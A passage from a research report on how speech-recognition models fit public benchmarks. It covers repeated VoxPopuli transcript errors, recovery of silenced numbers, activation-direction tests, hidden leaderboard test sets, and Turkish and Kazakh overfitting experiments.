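| Qwen3-ASR | Alibaba | 9% | 19% |
| Moonshine Streaming | Moonshine AI | 6% | 14% |
| Voxtral Mini | Mistral | 4% | 9% |
| Kimi-Audio | Moonshot | 3% | 7% |
| Whisper large-v3 | OpenAI | 2% | 8% |

The six models at the top of the table also have the six lowest WERs on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%. Every model with a WER of 6.5% or more repeats at most 10% of the flagged errors.

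The two figures are bound to be somewhat linked, because repeating a mistake in the reference lowers WER against that reference. The flagged places affect about 3% of reference words. Cohere Transcribe repeats 30% of them and Whisper 2%, a difference that would lower Cohere Transcribe's WER by roughly 0.28 × 3, or 0.8 points, relative to Whisper's. The two groups of models are at least 0.7 points apart, so repeated mistakes could explain much of the gap. On a leaderboard that averages eight test sets, 0.8 points on one set changes the average by only 0.1, about a sixth of the gap between first and tenth place in March 2026.

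For most models, acceptance rates are about twice as high on human-marked errors as on panel-marked ones. People marked some errors that the panel had missed, mostly in formatting, where a model can match the reference without contradicting the speaker. Whisper's rate also rises, from 2% to 8%, so part of the increase is probably unrelated to the benchmark. More importantly, the order of the models hardly changes, so the panel's own habits didn't determine which models looked bad.

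Some flagged places may reflect an editor's convention, such as a missing "thank you" or "in a position" where the speaker said "in a role", and models that repeat these could be matching that convention. Convention doesn't explain "more than 1 amendments" where the speaker said 1,600. Lebryk and colleagues show that Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Phi-4 and Parakeet all wrote "1" or "one" there, while the other seven models wrote the correct number.

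### Writing a number that nobody can hear

A model can also follow a correct reference when the sound is missing. The researchers silenced a number in the recording, along with 120 milliseconds on each side, and checked whether the model still wrote it. If a clip contained the number several times, they silenced every occurrence. They chose numbers because the surrounding words seldom reveal them. The speech about amendments also mentions "the 2011 draft budget", and one of the 11 models wrote "2011" after the researchers had silenced it.

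On LibriSpeech, some of the strongest models wrote between 30% and 40% of the numbers that had been silenced in the audio. The rate was lower on the new audiobooks. That difference alone doesn't prove that the models respond to the sound of the benchmark. LibriSpeech's books are in the public domain, so a model built on a language model may have been trained on their text, and the new narrators may have picked less familiar books.

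The VoxPopuli results depend heavily on one model, Cohere Transcribe, which wrote 18.5% of the silenced numbers in VoxPopuli and 7.4% of those in the new parliamentary recordings. Canary-Qwen and Granite each wrote 5.1% in VoxPopuli and 6.2% in the new recordings. Whisper, which almost never repeats reference errors, wrote 8.3% in VoxPopuli, more than Canary-Qwen or Granite.

Cohere Transcribe's recoveries are hard to explain as lucky guesses. The researchers selected 62 numbers to which the models typically assigned a very low probability when the whole clip was silent. For a four-character number, the cut-off corresponds to a probability of less than one in a million. Cohere Transcribe produced 36% of these numbers, compared with 27% of the whole set. Canary-Qwen's rate was also higher on these numbers, at 24% compared with 14%. Leftover sound at the edges of the silence is an unlikely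 explanation, since Moonshine was given the same clips and recovered none of the 62 numbers.

A more sensitive measure, audio lift, covers cases where a model comes close to writing the number but doesn't. It compares the probability of the reference's wording $r$ given the recording $x$ with its probability given total silence $x_\varnothing$:

$$\lambda(r)=\frac{\log p(r\mid x)-\log p(r\mid x_\varnothing)}{|r|}$$

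Here $|r|$ is the number of characters in the wording, and $x$ is the clip with only the number silenced. The model receives the same preceding text both times, so a positive lift means the remaining sound made the missing number more likely. On VoxPopuli, Cohere Transcribe's average lift was 1.52, which would multiply the probability of a four-character number such as "2011" by about 440.

Positive lift isn't suspicious by itself, because the speaker may later say something that narrows down the number, and a model that processes the whole clip can use it. Whisper's lift on the same recordings was 0.70. The revealing comparison is between two voices reading the same sentence, because only the sound differs.

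### "Mr" in parliament and "Mister" in novels

VoxPopuli's references always have "Mr", while LibriSpeech's have "Mister". A model that always writes "Mr" agrees with every VoxPopuli reference, but it may have no idea which benchmark the clip comes from. The researchers therefore calculated a switch rate, the smaller of two acceptance rates:

$$s=\min\{P(\text{writes Mr}\mid\text{reference has Mr}),\;P(\text{writes Mister}\mid\text{reference has Mister})\}$$

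A model that always uses one spelling has a switch rate of zero. A model that writes "Mr" at random with the same probability p everywhere has a rate equal to the smaller of p and 1 − p, which can't exceed 50%. A rate clearly above 50% means the model's choice depends on something in the clip. Six of the 11 models passed that threshold, and some came close to 90%.

None of the recognisers gained anything on the leaderboard by matching a benchmark's spelling, because Hugging Face's normaliser turns "Mr" into "Mister" before scoring. They probably learned the habit from ordinary training on transcripts from both sources. A recogniser can therefore learn to associate a benchmark with its spelling even when the ranking doesn't reward it.

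The choice between "any one" and "anyone" affects the score because the normaliser has no rule that joins the two words, and its list of spelling variants works on one word at a time. LibriSpeech's references contain both forms, so identifying the data set isn't enough to predict which form a reference uses. Eight models had switch rates above 50%.

In a LibriSpeech sentence about not shooting "any one", six of the 11 models used the reference's old two-word spacing. In another, about what the captain "or anyone else of his time" understood, nine used the modern form, also matching the reference. The models could have produced these results without memorising the transcripts, because old-fashioned prose tends to come with old-fashioned spelling, and a model could pick up that pattern from the words of the sentence.

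### One sentence in several voices

Lebryk and colleagues synthesised the same sentences in different voices to find out which features of a clip lead a model to follow the reference. The table gives their results for the VoxPopuli clip whose reference leaves out "Thank you" before "Mr President".

| Recording | Models that omitted "Thank you" |
|---|---|
| Original VoxPopuli clip | 6 of 11 |
| Synthetic copy of the same speaker's voice | 5 of 11 |
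| Synthetic copy of a parliamentary speaker from 2026 | 1 of 11 |
| Generic synthetic voice | 0 of 11 |

The six models that omitted the thanks are also the six that most often repeat reference errors. Only Phi-4 still omitted them in the 2026 speaker's voice. Some models also wrote the title differently between versions of the clip. Canary-Qwen wrote "Mr" for the original, as VoxPopuli does, and "Mr." with a full stop for the 2026 voice. Even Qwen3-ASR, which kept the thanks every time, wrote "Mr." for the original and "Mister" for both copies.

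The larger experiment copied the voice of a VoxPopuli test speaker other than the one in the original clip. The models still tended to repeat the reference's mistakes, so the effect doesn't require the original speaker's voice. With a generic voice, Cohere Transcribe, Canary-Qwen, Parakeet and Granite repeated fewer than 2% of the errors. The audio in all these clips had the correct words, and the researchers kept only clips that at least one model transcribed perfectly.

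Audio lift for silenced numbers also depends on the voice. The next table gives averages for 115 sentences.

| Model | Original clip | Copy of another VoxPopuli speaker | Copy of a 2026 speaker | Generic voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 1.52 | 1.26 | 0.92 | 0.54 |
| Canary-Qwen | 1.22 | 1.05 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Higgs | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.11 |
| Phi-4 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
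| Granite | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Whisper | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 1.01 |
| Qwen3-ASR | −0.60 | −0.56 | −1.06 | −1.14 |

For Cohere Transcribe, a generic synthetic voice lowers the advantage on a four-character number from a factor of about 440 to about 9. The words are the same, so the drop must come from the sound. The general cause can't be that synthetic speech is cleaner than a parliamentary recording, because synthetic copies of VoxPopuli speakers have much less effect, and Whisper's lift rises when the speech is synthetic.

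Two results fit the pattern less well. Granite matches the "Mr" and "Mister" conventions on real recordings but not with any synthetic voice, so changes in its output on synthetic clips may be weak evidence about the benchmark. Qwen3-ASR, which isn't one of the six, shows a drop almost as large as Canary-Qwen's between the original clips and the 2026 voices. The researchers discount this because its lift is negative throughout, meaning the sound made the missing number less likely than silence did. The drop still suggests some sensitivity to the voice outside the six.

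### New speeches from the same parliament

Synthetic copies of VoxPopuli sentences cannot show whether the models have learned a convention for parliamentary speech in general. The real recordings from June 2026 can test this because their transcripts have the same typical faults as VoxPopuli's, including missing courtesies. A model that had learned the general convention should repeat those faults about as often on these recordings as on VoxPopuli sentences.

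Most of the six models had lower acceptance rates on the new speeches than on VoxPopuli. Cohere Transcribe's rate fell from 30% to 12%, and Canary-Qwen's from 23% to 15%. Phi-4 was the exception, with 19% on both. It seems to have learned a habit that applies to European Parliament speeches in general.

The average for the other five models rose from 5% on VoxPopuli to 11% on the new speeches, while the average for the six fell from 22% to 15%. The gap between the groups shrank from 17 points to 4. The five probably rose because the panel's flags are less reliable on the new recordings, where the reference may sometimes be right or the speech unclear. If so, about 11% is a fairer baseline there than zero, and most of the six exceed it only slightly.

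The six models therefore respond to something narrower than the genre. It may be something in the sound of the older recordings, such as the effect of the microphones or of the parliament's audio compression. A synthetic copy of a voice can carry over some of that sound, which would explain why copies of VoxPopuli speakers work better than copies of speakers from 2026.

### Cutting the clip and adding other speech

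If a model responds to the character of the whole recording, removing most of it should weaken the effect. The researchers cut clips down to the disputed words, one word on either side, and a quarter of a second of extra sound. They also tried the reverse, leaving the whole clip unchanged and adding eight seconds of unrelated conversation after a short pause at the end.

| Model | Whole clip | Cut to the disputed words | Conversation appended |
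|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | 30% | 13% | 6% |
| Canary-Qwen | 23% | 12% | 5% |
| Granite | 21% | 12% | 20% |
| Higgs | 21% | 12% | 3% |
| Phi-4 | 19% | 9% | 5% |
| Parakeet | 18% | 8% | 6% |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9% | 9% | 4% |
| Whisper | 2% | 5% | 2% |

Cutting the clip roughly halves the acceptance rate of the six models. Some errors remain in the cut clips because a word is harder to recognise without its context, and Whisper's rate goes up a little for the same reason.

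Appending conversation works even better, except with Granite. Cohere Transcribe's rate falls from 30% to 6%, although the part of the clip that it gets wrong hasn't changed. The added length isn't responsible, since appending eight seconds of another VoxPopuli speech didn't change the rates. Whether the recogniser keeps "Thank you" at the start of a speech therefore depends on what somebody else says after the speech has ended.

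Adding VoxPopuli speech to a recording can also bring the mistakes back. The researchers took sentences read in the voices of 2026 speakers, which the models had transcribed correctly, and appended either a VoxPopuli clip or a control clip. The acceptance rate was higher with the VoxPopuli clip than with the control by 10 points for Phi-4, 9 for Canary-Qwen, 7 for Higgs and Cohere Transcribe, and 4 for Parakeet. Granite again showed no clear effect. With generic voices, the difference was under 2 points for every model, so a few seconds of parliamentary speech are not enough on their own to make the models treat just any recording as VoxPopuli.

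The models also differ in how they respond to added noise. A moderate level of hiss, which hardly affected overall WER, cut Canary-Qwen's acceptance rate from 22% to 3%, Parakeet's from 17% to 4% and Higgs's from 20% to 7%. Cohere Transcribe stayed at 29%, and Granite and Phi-4 also continued to follow the benchmark against the audio. Some researchers build new benchmarks by adding noise or echo to old recordings. Such a benchmark would have the same problem as the original for at least three of these models.

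### Where the model overrides the sound

The mistake could arise in a model's encoder or its decoder. The encoder turns each short stretch of audio into a list of numbers, called activations.

Activation patching can help show whether a mistake arises in the encoder or the decoder. The researchers took cases in which a model repeated the reference's mistake on the whole clip but transcribed the words correctly from a short excerpt. They encoded the excerpt by itself, pasted the result into the encoding of the whole clip, and ran the decoder again. When the reference had added a word, patching often removed it from the output, so in those cases the mistake was already in the encoding. When the reference had left words out, patching never restored them in Cohere Transcribe, Granite or Canary-Qwen. This suggests that the decoder omits them, although patching may also have failed because activations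 from an isolated excerpt fit badly with those around them.

On whole clips, five of the six models never transcribed the opening "Thank you", and Higgs wrote it 6% of the time. When the researchers had Phi-4 and Granite translate the same audio into Spanish, the thanks appeared in 61% of Phi-4's translations and 39% of Granite's. Restricting the decoder to the part of the encoding that covers the opening words restored them in 89% of cases for Phi-4, but only 5% for Canary-Qwen. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 18 or 19 clips, so only the large differences mean much. In Phi-4, at least, the words had reached the decoder, which left them out when transcribing.

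The strongest test changes the activations directly. The researchers took 22 of the new parliamentary clips and appended VoxPopuli speech to one copy of each and audiobook speech to another. They then averaged the encoder's activations over the original part only, and subtracted:

$$d=\frac{1}{22}\sum_{i=1}^{22}\left(\bar h_i^{\,\text{VoxPopuli}}-\bar h_i^{\,\text{audiobook}}\right)$$

The original part is the same in both copies, so d captures how VoxPopuli speech later in a recording changes the encoding of the audio before it. The researchers could then remove d, by subtracting each activation's component along it, or add more of it.

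Removing the direction d from a single layer lowered the acceptance rate from 30% to 4% in Cohere Transcribe, from 23% to 2% in Canary-Qwen and from 18% to 1% in Parakeet, but only from 21% to 14% in Granite. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In these models, removing d raised WER against VoxPopuli's original references but lowered it by 25% to 40% against the corrected ones.

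That improvement applies only to the 745 clips with flagged errors, and the corrected transcripts come from the panel of models. The improvement would be smaller over all of VoxPopuli, where most clips have no flagged error.

Adding the direction d had a weaker effect. For sentences in a generic voice, the acceptance rate rose from 1% to 10% in Canary-Qwen, from 2% to 7% in Cohere Transcribe, and by less in Parakeet and Granite. These rates are all far below the rate on real VoxPopuli clips. In three models, the direction seems necessary for most of the behaviour but not sufficient to produce it.

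The method failed with the remaining two models. Phi-4's rate stayed at 20% when the researchers removed d, perhaps because the choice happens in its decoder. In Higgs, a small change had almost no effect, and a larger one raised WER from 6% to 27%. Appending conversation changes both models' output, so they too depend on the rest of the recording, but changing one encoder layer cannot undo that dependence.

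### Recognising the benchmark or remembering its answers

Hume had published a shorter version of these tests in July 2026 as part of *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, which interprets repeated errors and recovered numbers as "audio-level memorization". The later experiments suggest that this description is too simple. The behaviour persisted in another speaker's voice and depended on what followed the sentence, which shouldn't happen if the systems had only memorised individual recordings. Both results are better explained by the systems recognising the benchmark.

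But recognising VoxPopuli only lets a model apply the habits that go with it. That is enough to explain a missing "Thank you", because the references omit it regularly. Omissions make up about 40% of the flagged places, so habits of omission could in principle produce acceptance rates as high as the six models'.

Cohere Transcribe writes a third of the silenced numbers that are nearly impossible for other models to guess. A habit can't supply a particular missing number, so the model was probably trained on some of those sentences, either as audio with transcripts or as text. Habit and memory also seem to work together. In one set of 157 clips, Cohere Transcribe recovered 10% of the silenced numbers, but only 5% after the researchers removed d, even though they had derived d from speeches given in 2026. This suggests that the sound of the benchmark makes remembered text easier to produce.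 The result needs repeating, because only 12 clips changed: the number was lost in 10 and gained in 2.

"More than 1 amendments" could belong to either category. A model may have memorised that sentence. But if VoxPopuli's number processing often dropped digits, the training transcripts would have the same fault, and a model could have learned to drop digits as a general rule.

Models get these words wrong on VoxPopuli but right elsewhere, so specialising in the benchmark's acoustic conditions can't explain the mistakes.

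### What might have caused it in training

Overlap between the speakers in VoxPopuli's training and test sets doesn't account for the effect. In the version on Hugging Face, 40% of the speakers in the test set also appear in the training set, so models could have learned their voices. But the six models repeated 22% of the errors for those speakers and 26% for speakers who appear only in the test set.

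Leaked benchmark transcripts don't fully explain the behaviour either. Many recent recognisers contain a language model trained on text collected online, which can include the transcripts. But Cohere Transcribe and Parakeet have no such language model and behave like the others. Text alone also couldn't teach a recogniser to link the mistakes to a sound.

*Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* does not establish the cause, but mentions leaked data, memorisation, and developers choosing between versions of a model by benchmark score as possibilities. Ordinary training on VoxPopuli's official training set could also be the cause, without any misconduct. The training transcripts came from the same procedure as the test transcripts, so they presumably omit courtesies just as often.

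The amount of training data may help explain the differences between models. Most of the six models were trained on less than 1 million hours of speech, while Qwen3-ASR, with a rate of 9%, was trained on 40 million. Whisper also had more data than Phi-4, Cohere Transcribe, Granite and Canary-Qwen. The public training sets for the leaderboard's English tests total about 9,500 hours. If a developer used all of them once, they would make up about 1% of a million hours but only 0.02% of 40 million, so their quirks would influence the model much less. But there are only 11 models, and they also differ in design, age and purpose, so this pattern doesn't yet establish a cause. Training the same model on different amounts of benchmark data would show whether the amount matters.

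### Faithful transcripts away from the benchmark

The evidence mostly suggests that the six models are competent recognisers. Given a generic voice, a short cut or some added conversation, they usually write what the speaker said. The researchers think a model of this kind can raise its benchmark score without changing how well it transcribes other speech. Someone who uses Parakeet for business meetings has no reason to expect it to drop "thank you".

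Phi-4 is a partial exception, because its habit extends to new speeches from the European Parliament. The evidence for the other five covers only particular places in the transcripts. It shows that they can get those words right in other settings, but not that the habit has left their overall accuracy on unrelated speech unharmed.

The tests provide little evidence about disfluencies, where conventions differ most. If a recogniser omitted repetitions only in recordings resembling VoxPopuli, it would do no harm to a speech therapist who needs them transcribed. But if it learned this from all its training data, it would omit repetitions in every kind of recording, and a test that looks for a difference between the benchmark and other recordings wouldn't detect the problem.

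The problem mainly affects people who choose a recogniser by its score. If one model has a WER of 5.5% on VoxPopuli and another has 6.5%, much of the difference may come from mistakes in the reference transcripts, though a buyer would expect the first model to make fewer mistakes.

Hume has a commercial interest in that conclusion. It publishes RW-Voice-EQ Bench, a rival to the public benchmarks it criticises, and it recommends that buyers rely on test data developers can't see, which its own benchmark uses. The results are more credible because Hugging Face put its name to the summary even though the findings reflect badly on its leaderboard, and because the team released its scripts and the models' unedited output, so the developers can check the figures. None of the developers seems to have replied publicly. The leaderboard has since added a "Benchmark fitting" tab, where Lebryk and colleagues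 report the repeated VoxPopuli errors and the spelling switches for every model it lists.

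## Leaderboard winners on hidden and independent tests

Hidden test sets stop developers from training a recogniser on the test recordings, because only the benchmark's owners have them. Akeret demonstrated this shortcut on the Swiss German benchmark, where a model apparently learned from the same transcripts used to score it. Several speech leaderboards added hidden sets in 2026. A system that wins on a public test set can do badly on a hidden one for several reasons, though people tend to suspect benchmark optimisation.

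### What a gap between two scores can show

Hidden recordings usually differ from public ones in sound, topic and accent, and often in how people transcribed them. Suppose a speaker says 100 content words and 8 one-word disfluencies, and the public reference transcripts leave out disfluencies while the hidden ones include them. Recogniser A gets 5 content words wrong and leaves out the disfluencies. Recogniser B gets 6 content words wrong and writes every disfluency.

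| Recogniser | Public set, clean references | Hidden set, verbatim references |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5/100 = 5% | 13/108 = 12.0% |
| B | 14/100 = 14% | 6/108 = 5.6% |

System A loses its lead over system B on the hidden set, even though it recognises more words than B on both test sets. This can happen without either developer having optimised for the benchmark.

Comparing two recognisers does remove some of the ambiguity. If the hidden recordings are simply harder, both error rates should rise, so one can look at how much the difference between the two changes:

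$$(A_{\text{hidden}}-B_{\text{hidden}})-(A_{\text{public}}-B_{\text{public}})$$

In the example this comes to about 15.5 points, all due to style. The formula cancels out difficulty that affects both recognisers equally, but not the effect of a convention that suits only one of them.

The origin of the hidden recordings also matters. If a benchmark's creators divide one collection into a public part and a hidden part, both parts have the same convention and similar acoustic conditions. A recogniser that memorised the public part should do worse on the hidden one. A recogniser that only learned the collection's convention, or its typical sound, should do well on both. An independently collected set can expose all three problems, but its score won't tell you which one you have found. (The new parliamentary speeches that Lebryk and colleagues used as controls fall somewhere in between.)

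### Call-centre recordings in 2020

*WER we are and WER we think we are* (Szymański, Żelasko and colleagues, 2020) was an early warning that public scores could mislead. Most of the researchers worked at Avaya, which sells telephone systems. They ran three commercial recognisers on 50 private call-centre conversations (2.2 hours of speech) and on two public sets of telephone conversations, Switchboard and CallHome. The best published error rates at the time were about 5% on Switchboard and 9% on CallHome.

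| Recogniser | Private calls | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 17.9% | 11.62% | 17.69% |
| System 2 | 19.2% | 11.45% | 18.6% |
| System 3 | 16.5% | 10.2% | 15.85% |

The error rates on the private calls are more than three times the best published figure for Switchboard. But the commercial systems also had about twice the published error rates on the public recordings, so much of the gap isn't due to the calls being private. Their error rates were only 0.2 to 0.7 points higher on the private calls than on CallHome.

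Szymański and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap on the public sets. Published tests usually made the task easier by giving the recogniser pre-cut stretches of speech, while the commercial systems received five-minute recordings and had to find the speech themselves. Research systems also typically used a language model built from the benchmark's own training transcripts, which, unlike the pre-cut speech, is a form of fitting to the benchmark.

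The content of the calls also had a large effect. The best of the three systems had a WER of 13.73% on one group of insurance calls and 20.95% on travel booking calls, which contain more dates, prices and names. This 7-point gap within one private collection is larger than the system's gap between Switchboard and the private calls.

For legal reasons the researchers couldn't release the calls or name the systems, so nobody else can check how the transcribers treated repetitions or how many mistakes the references contain.

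### The Open ASR Leaderboard's private recordings

In May 2026, Hugging Face added about 30 hours of hidden recordings to the Open ASR Leaderboard. The recordings come from the speech data suppliers Appen and DataoceanAI and form 11 splits, or separately scored portions.

| Supplier | Speech | Accents | Splits | Hours | Splits whose transcripts keep disfluencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appen | Read | Australian, Canadian, Indian, American | 4 | 5.4 | 0 |
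| Appen | Conversation | Indian, American | 3 | 4.7 | 3 |
| DataoceanAI | Read | American, British | 2 | 4.9 | 2 |
| DataoceanAI | Conversation | American, British | 2 | 14.8 | 2 |

The maintainers run each model on these recordings themselves, after checking the developer's results on the public sets. They publish five averages: overall, read speech, conversational speech, American accents, and other accents. They don't publish scores for individual splits, so that developers can't raise their average by targeting one supplier or accent.

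The leaderboard's default average excludes the private sets. Visitors can include them, and a "Rank Δ" column then shows how far each model moves. The May announcement doesn't name any model that rose or fell.

Those movements would be hard to interpret anyway, because the private sets use a different mix of transcription conventions. Seven of the 11 private splits keep disfluencies, compared with four of the eight public English sets in March 2026. Each supplier counts for half of the private average. If splits are weighted equally within each supplier's half, those that keep disfluencies make up 71% of the average. A recogniser that always leaves out disfluencies could therefore drop in the ranking when a visitor includes the private sets, even if nobody had tuned it to the public ones.

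The size of this effect is uncertain. The leaderboard's normaliser deletes fillers, and people reading aloud repeat few words, so most of the effect would come from the conversational splits. All five conversational splits keep disfluencies, while only two of the six read splits do. The difference between a model's conversational and read averages therefore partly reflects its transcription style. Scores for each split would help outsiders separate style from accuracy, but would also give developers the information they need to target a split.

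### Suppliers that also sell training data

Commenting on the announcement, Wei Chu, a researcher at Olewave, pointed out that both suppliers also sell data to companies that train speech recognisers. Chu urged caution about mixing the suppliers' recordings into the evaluation, and complained that good open data sets get overlooked because their creators have no sales teams.

One of the maintainers agreed and said this was why the default average excluded the new sets. The maintainer added that anyone can propose a data set through the project's public code repository. Hugging Face had asked both companies not to give the test recordings to clients, but had already acknowledged in the announcement that similar recordings from the same supplier could still help a model. It hoped that having more than one supplier would balance out the advantage.

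This is a reasonable answer for the main ranking, but it doesn't help someone who includes the private sets because they distrust the public ones. A developer who buys conversational recordings from Appen can train a model on the habits of Appen's transcribers without any test data leaking. If learning those habits lowers the model's WER by 1 point on Appen's splits, its private average falls by half a point. Using a second supplier therefore halves the advantage for a developer who buys from only one of the companies, but a developer who buys from both can keep all of it.

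Appen (2026) lists "curating data that mirrors known evaluation distributions" as one way to game a leaderboard in its account of the project. Training on data from the company that made the test would be a convenient way to do this.

The leaderboard has since gained more suppliers. *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Bezzam, 2026) announced two more accents in November. *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language* (Bezzam, Banga and colleagues) describes Monsoon, a pair of test sets, one for Indian English and one for Hindi. Each set has a public and a private part with different speakers. In all, there are 4,888 speakers from hundreds of Indian districts.

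Because both parts come from one collection, Monsoon should be good at detecting memorisation. If a model's lead over its rivals is much larger on the public part than on the private part, its developers probably used the public recordings. But a model that had learned Monsoon's transcription habits would do well on both parts. The objection about suppliers also applies, since Voice Arena, which produced the sets with Hugging Face, promotes Monsoon recordings as training data. It reports that training on them lowers WER on every benchmark it has tried, including some the recordings weren't designed for. That may well be a real improvement in recognition, but it would still give Voice Arena's customers an advantage on the Monsoon test.

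### A hidden set where the leader stays ahead

A system that leads on public recordings can also lead on hidden ones. Half of the score in Artificial Analysis's February 2026 index comes from AA-AgentTalk, a set of 469 hidden clips in which people read out requests to voice agents, call centres and similar services. ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 came first on these clips with a WER of 1.6%. On the public recordings, it came first on earnings calls, with 4.1%, and within 0.1 points of first on parliamentary speeches, with 1.8%.

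Here the hidden score is lower than the public ones, presumably because scripted requests are easier to transcribe than earnings calls. A raw gap between scores therefore means little, and the order of the systems is more informative. AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro came second on the hidden clips but wasn't in the top three on either public set. It may be particularly good at this kind of speech, or the other systems may rank higher on the public sets partly because of their familiarity with public data.

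In September 2026 StepFun, a Chinese company, took first place in the index with a WER of 1.7%, down from 4.7% for its previous model, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *StepFun's StepAudio 3 ASR takes the top non-streaming speech-to-text spot* (2026). If the hidden clips still counted for half of the score, the new model's WER on them was at most 3.4%, even if it made no errors on the public recordings.

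### A Turkish model that won its leaderboard

Gündüz (2026), in *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution*, gives the most detailed account of a public leaderboard winner failing elsewhere. The winner is a Turkish recogniser that Gündüz developed at Istanbul Technical University. The Open ASR Leaderboard doesn't cover Turkish, so developers compare their models on a board that a member of the Hugging Face community runs.

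Gündüz started from Whisper large-v3-turbo, a faster version of Whisper with a much smaller decoder, and trained a small set of additional weights on 997 hours of Turkish speech. Gündüz aimed to match the kinds of speech in the board's public tests. More than half of the data came from podcasts, and 57 hours came from the training portion of one of the board's test sets. The board's maintainer then ran the model, so Gündüz had no control over the scoring.

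| Test set | Access | Gündüz's model | Whisper large-v3 | Whisper turbo, the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MediaSpeech, from media channels | Public | 9.02% | 11.93% | 12.17% |
| Common Voice, read sentences | Public | 8.73% | 9.53% | – |
| TurkishVoice, synthetic news | Public | 11.92% | 10.67% | 11.54% |
| Medical speech | Hidden | 6.05% | 6.03% | 6.18% |
| Noisy real-world recordings | Hidden | 12.82% | 11.35% | 11.87% |
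| Average of the five | – | 9.71% | 9.90% | – |

Gündüz's model came first on MediaSpeech, on Common Voice and on the overall average, although two of the five sets in that average were hidden. On the noisy hidden recordings it came fourth, behind three versions of Whisper that had not been adapted to Turkish. Gündüz had started from one of those three, and the additional training lowered its WER by 3.15 points on MediaSpeech but raised it by 0.95 points on the noisy recordings.

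What the model was trained on predicts its results better than whether a test set was hidden. The model also lost to its starting point on TurkishVoice, which is public, and roughly tied with it on the hidden medical speech. Its two clear wins came on the kinds of speech covered by the 997 hours of training data, which contained no synthetic news. Medical speech was absent too, but all three models did about equally well on it, perhaps because it was easy.

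Gündüz treats the hidden test result as a warning sign but doesn't base the argument on it. Only the leaderboard's maintainer can run a model on the noisy recordings, and nobody else knows exactly what they contain.

### One hundred sentences in twenty conditions

A software certification centre at the same university ran a second test on 100 sentences from FLEURS, a public collection of recordings of people reading sentences translated from Wikipedia. The centre checked the transcripts by hand, then made 20 versions of each recording: the original, three levels of background noise, four levels of audio compression, and the 12 combinations of noise and compression.

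| Model | Original | Noise | Compression | Both | All 20 versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper turbo, unmodified | 6.55% | 9.12% | 7.11% | 13.01% | 10.92% |
| Successor with more varied training data | 7.43% | 10.66% | 8.30% | 14.35% | 12.24% |
| Leaderboard winner | 9.18% | 12.03% | 9.36% | 15.59% | 13.49% |
| Successor trained mostly on the board's synthetic news | 10.58% | 14.33% | 11.04% | 17.31% | 15.27% |

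Unmodified Whisper beat the leaderboard winner in every column and also beat the four later models that Gündüz derived from the winner. Averaged over all 20 versions, the winner trailed Whisper by 2.56 points (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 4.22). The successor that Gündüz trained most heavily on one of the board's test domains performed worst.

The winner should have had an advantage here, because its training data included 8.3 hours of FLEURS and Gündüz had used another part of FLEURS to decide when to stop training.

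Gündüz calls the problem "acoustic narrowing": additional training makes a model better on the speech it was given and worse than its starting point on other speech. The term covers whole kinds of speech, which differ in topic, formality and speakers as well as in sound. The winner got worse at transcribing people reading sentences aloud, even in good conditions. Its deficit is 2.6 points on the original recordings and between 2.3 and 2.9 points on the degraded ones, so despite the word "acoustic", the model didn't become especially sensitive to noise or compression.

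The certification centre had no part in building the models, but it belongs to Gündüz's university and supplied the computers. Gündüz also ran the adapted models under the centre's procedure. The per-sentence outputs are public, so others can recompute the figures.

### How the selection test hid the loss

To choose a replacement for the winner, Gündüz assembled three test sets of 120 clips. One was meant to catch this problem by resembling the noisy hidden recordings, but its clips came from a collection of broadcasts that also supplied training data.

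On the 120 clips, the more varied successor had a WER of 7.52%, compared with 7.79% for Whisper large-v3 and 8.00% for Whisper turbo. On the 20-condition test, it was 1.32 points worse than Whisper turbo. A developer who relied on the 120 clips would have concluded that the additional training had made the model more robust. The 20-condition test included the successor but not the leaderboard winner, and the maintainer never scored the successor on the hidden recordings.

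A lead of half a point on 120 clips could be partly luck, but testing on more clips from the same source doesn't show whether the lead holds on other speech. Gündüz later used 4,181 clips held back from a collection of YouTube speech that also supplied training data. A new model beat unmodified Whisper by 3.3 points on those clips but only matched it on FLEURS. No clip appeared in both training and testing, but the recording conditions and collection method were the same. Like a paired public and private test set, a test of this kind can detect a model that has memorised individual clips but can't reveal what the whole collection lacks.

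Gündüz therefore recommends that developers choose between models using at least one set of recordings that someone else collected and that shares no source with the training data. Turkish has few such collections. Gündüz admits that the later work doesn't fully follow this advice either.

### The same experiment in Kazakh

To test whether this was specific to Turkish, Gündüz trained Whisper large-v3 on 12.5 hours of read Kazakh speech from Common Voice and FLEURS, and selected a checkpoint using other clips from the same two sources. WER fell from 33.19% to 31.90% on FLEURS, but rose from 57.39% to 58.64% on KSC2, a Kazakh dataset not used for training or selection.

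The increase was largest for podcasts, at 4 points. Speeches in parliament, which are closer to reading aloud than the other kinds of speech in KSC2, improved by 5.7 points, though that result isn't reliable after allowing for the number of comparisons. Both versions got more than half the words in the podcasts wrong, so neither would be much use for Kazakh podcasts. The experiment is better evidence of the direction of the effect than of how much harm it does in practice.

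Gündüz also cites another team's Kazakh results. A model trained on Common Voice and FLEURS had a WER of 13.8% on KSC2, compared with 9.3% for a different model that had been trained on KSC2. The comparison shows that selecting on familiar sources can favour a model that is weak elsewhere, but it doesn't show that training made the model worse than it was at the start.

### One model got worse and another got better

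The next experiment tested whether narrowing depends on the recogniser. Gündüz compared Whisper large-v3, whose decoder uses the text it has already produced, with MMS, a multilingual CTC model that has no such decoder. The training and test recordings all came from KSC2, which was new to both models. Gündüz trained a similar share of each model's weights on 12.5 hours of crowdsourced recordings, then tested both models on five other kinds of speech.

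| Speech not used in training | Change in Whisper's WER | Change in MMS's WER |
|---|---|---|
| All five kinds | +2.23 points | −3.46 points |
| Parliament | −10.02 | −3.52 |
| Television news | +1.76 | −4.44 |
| Radio | +3.56 | −3.43 |
| Talk shows | +6.58 | −1.49 |
| Podcasts | +6.72 | −2.93 |

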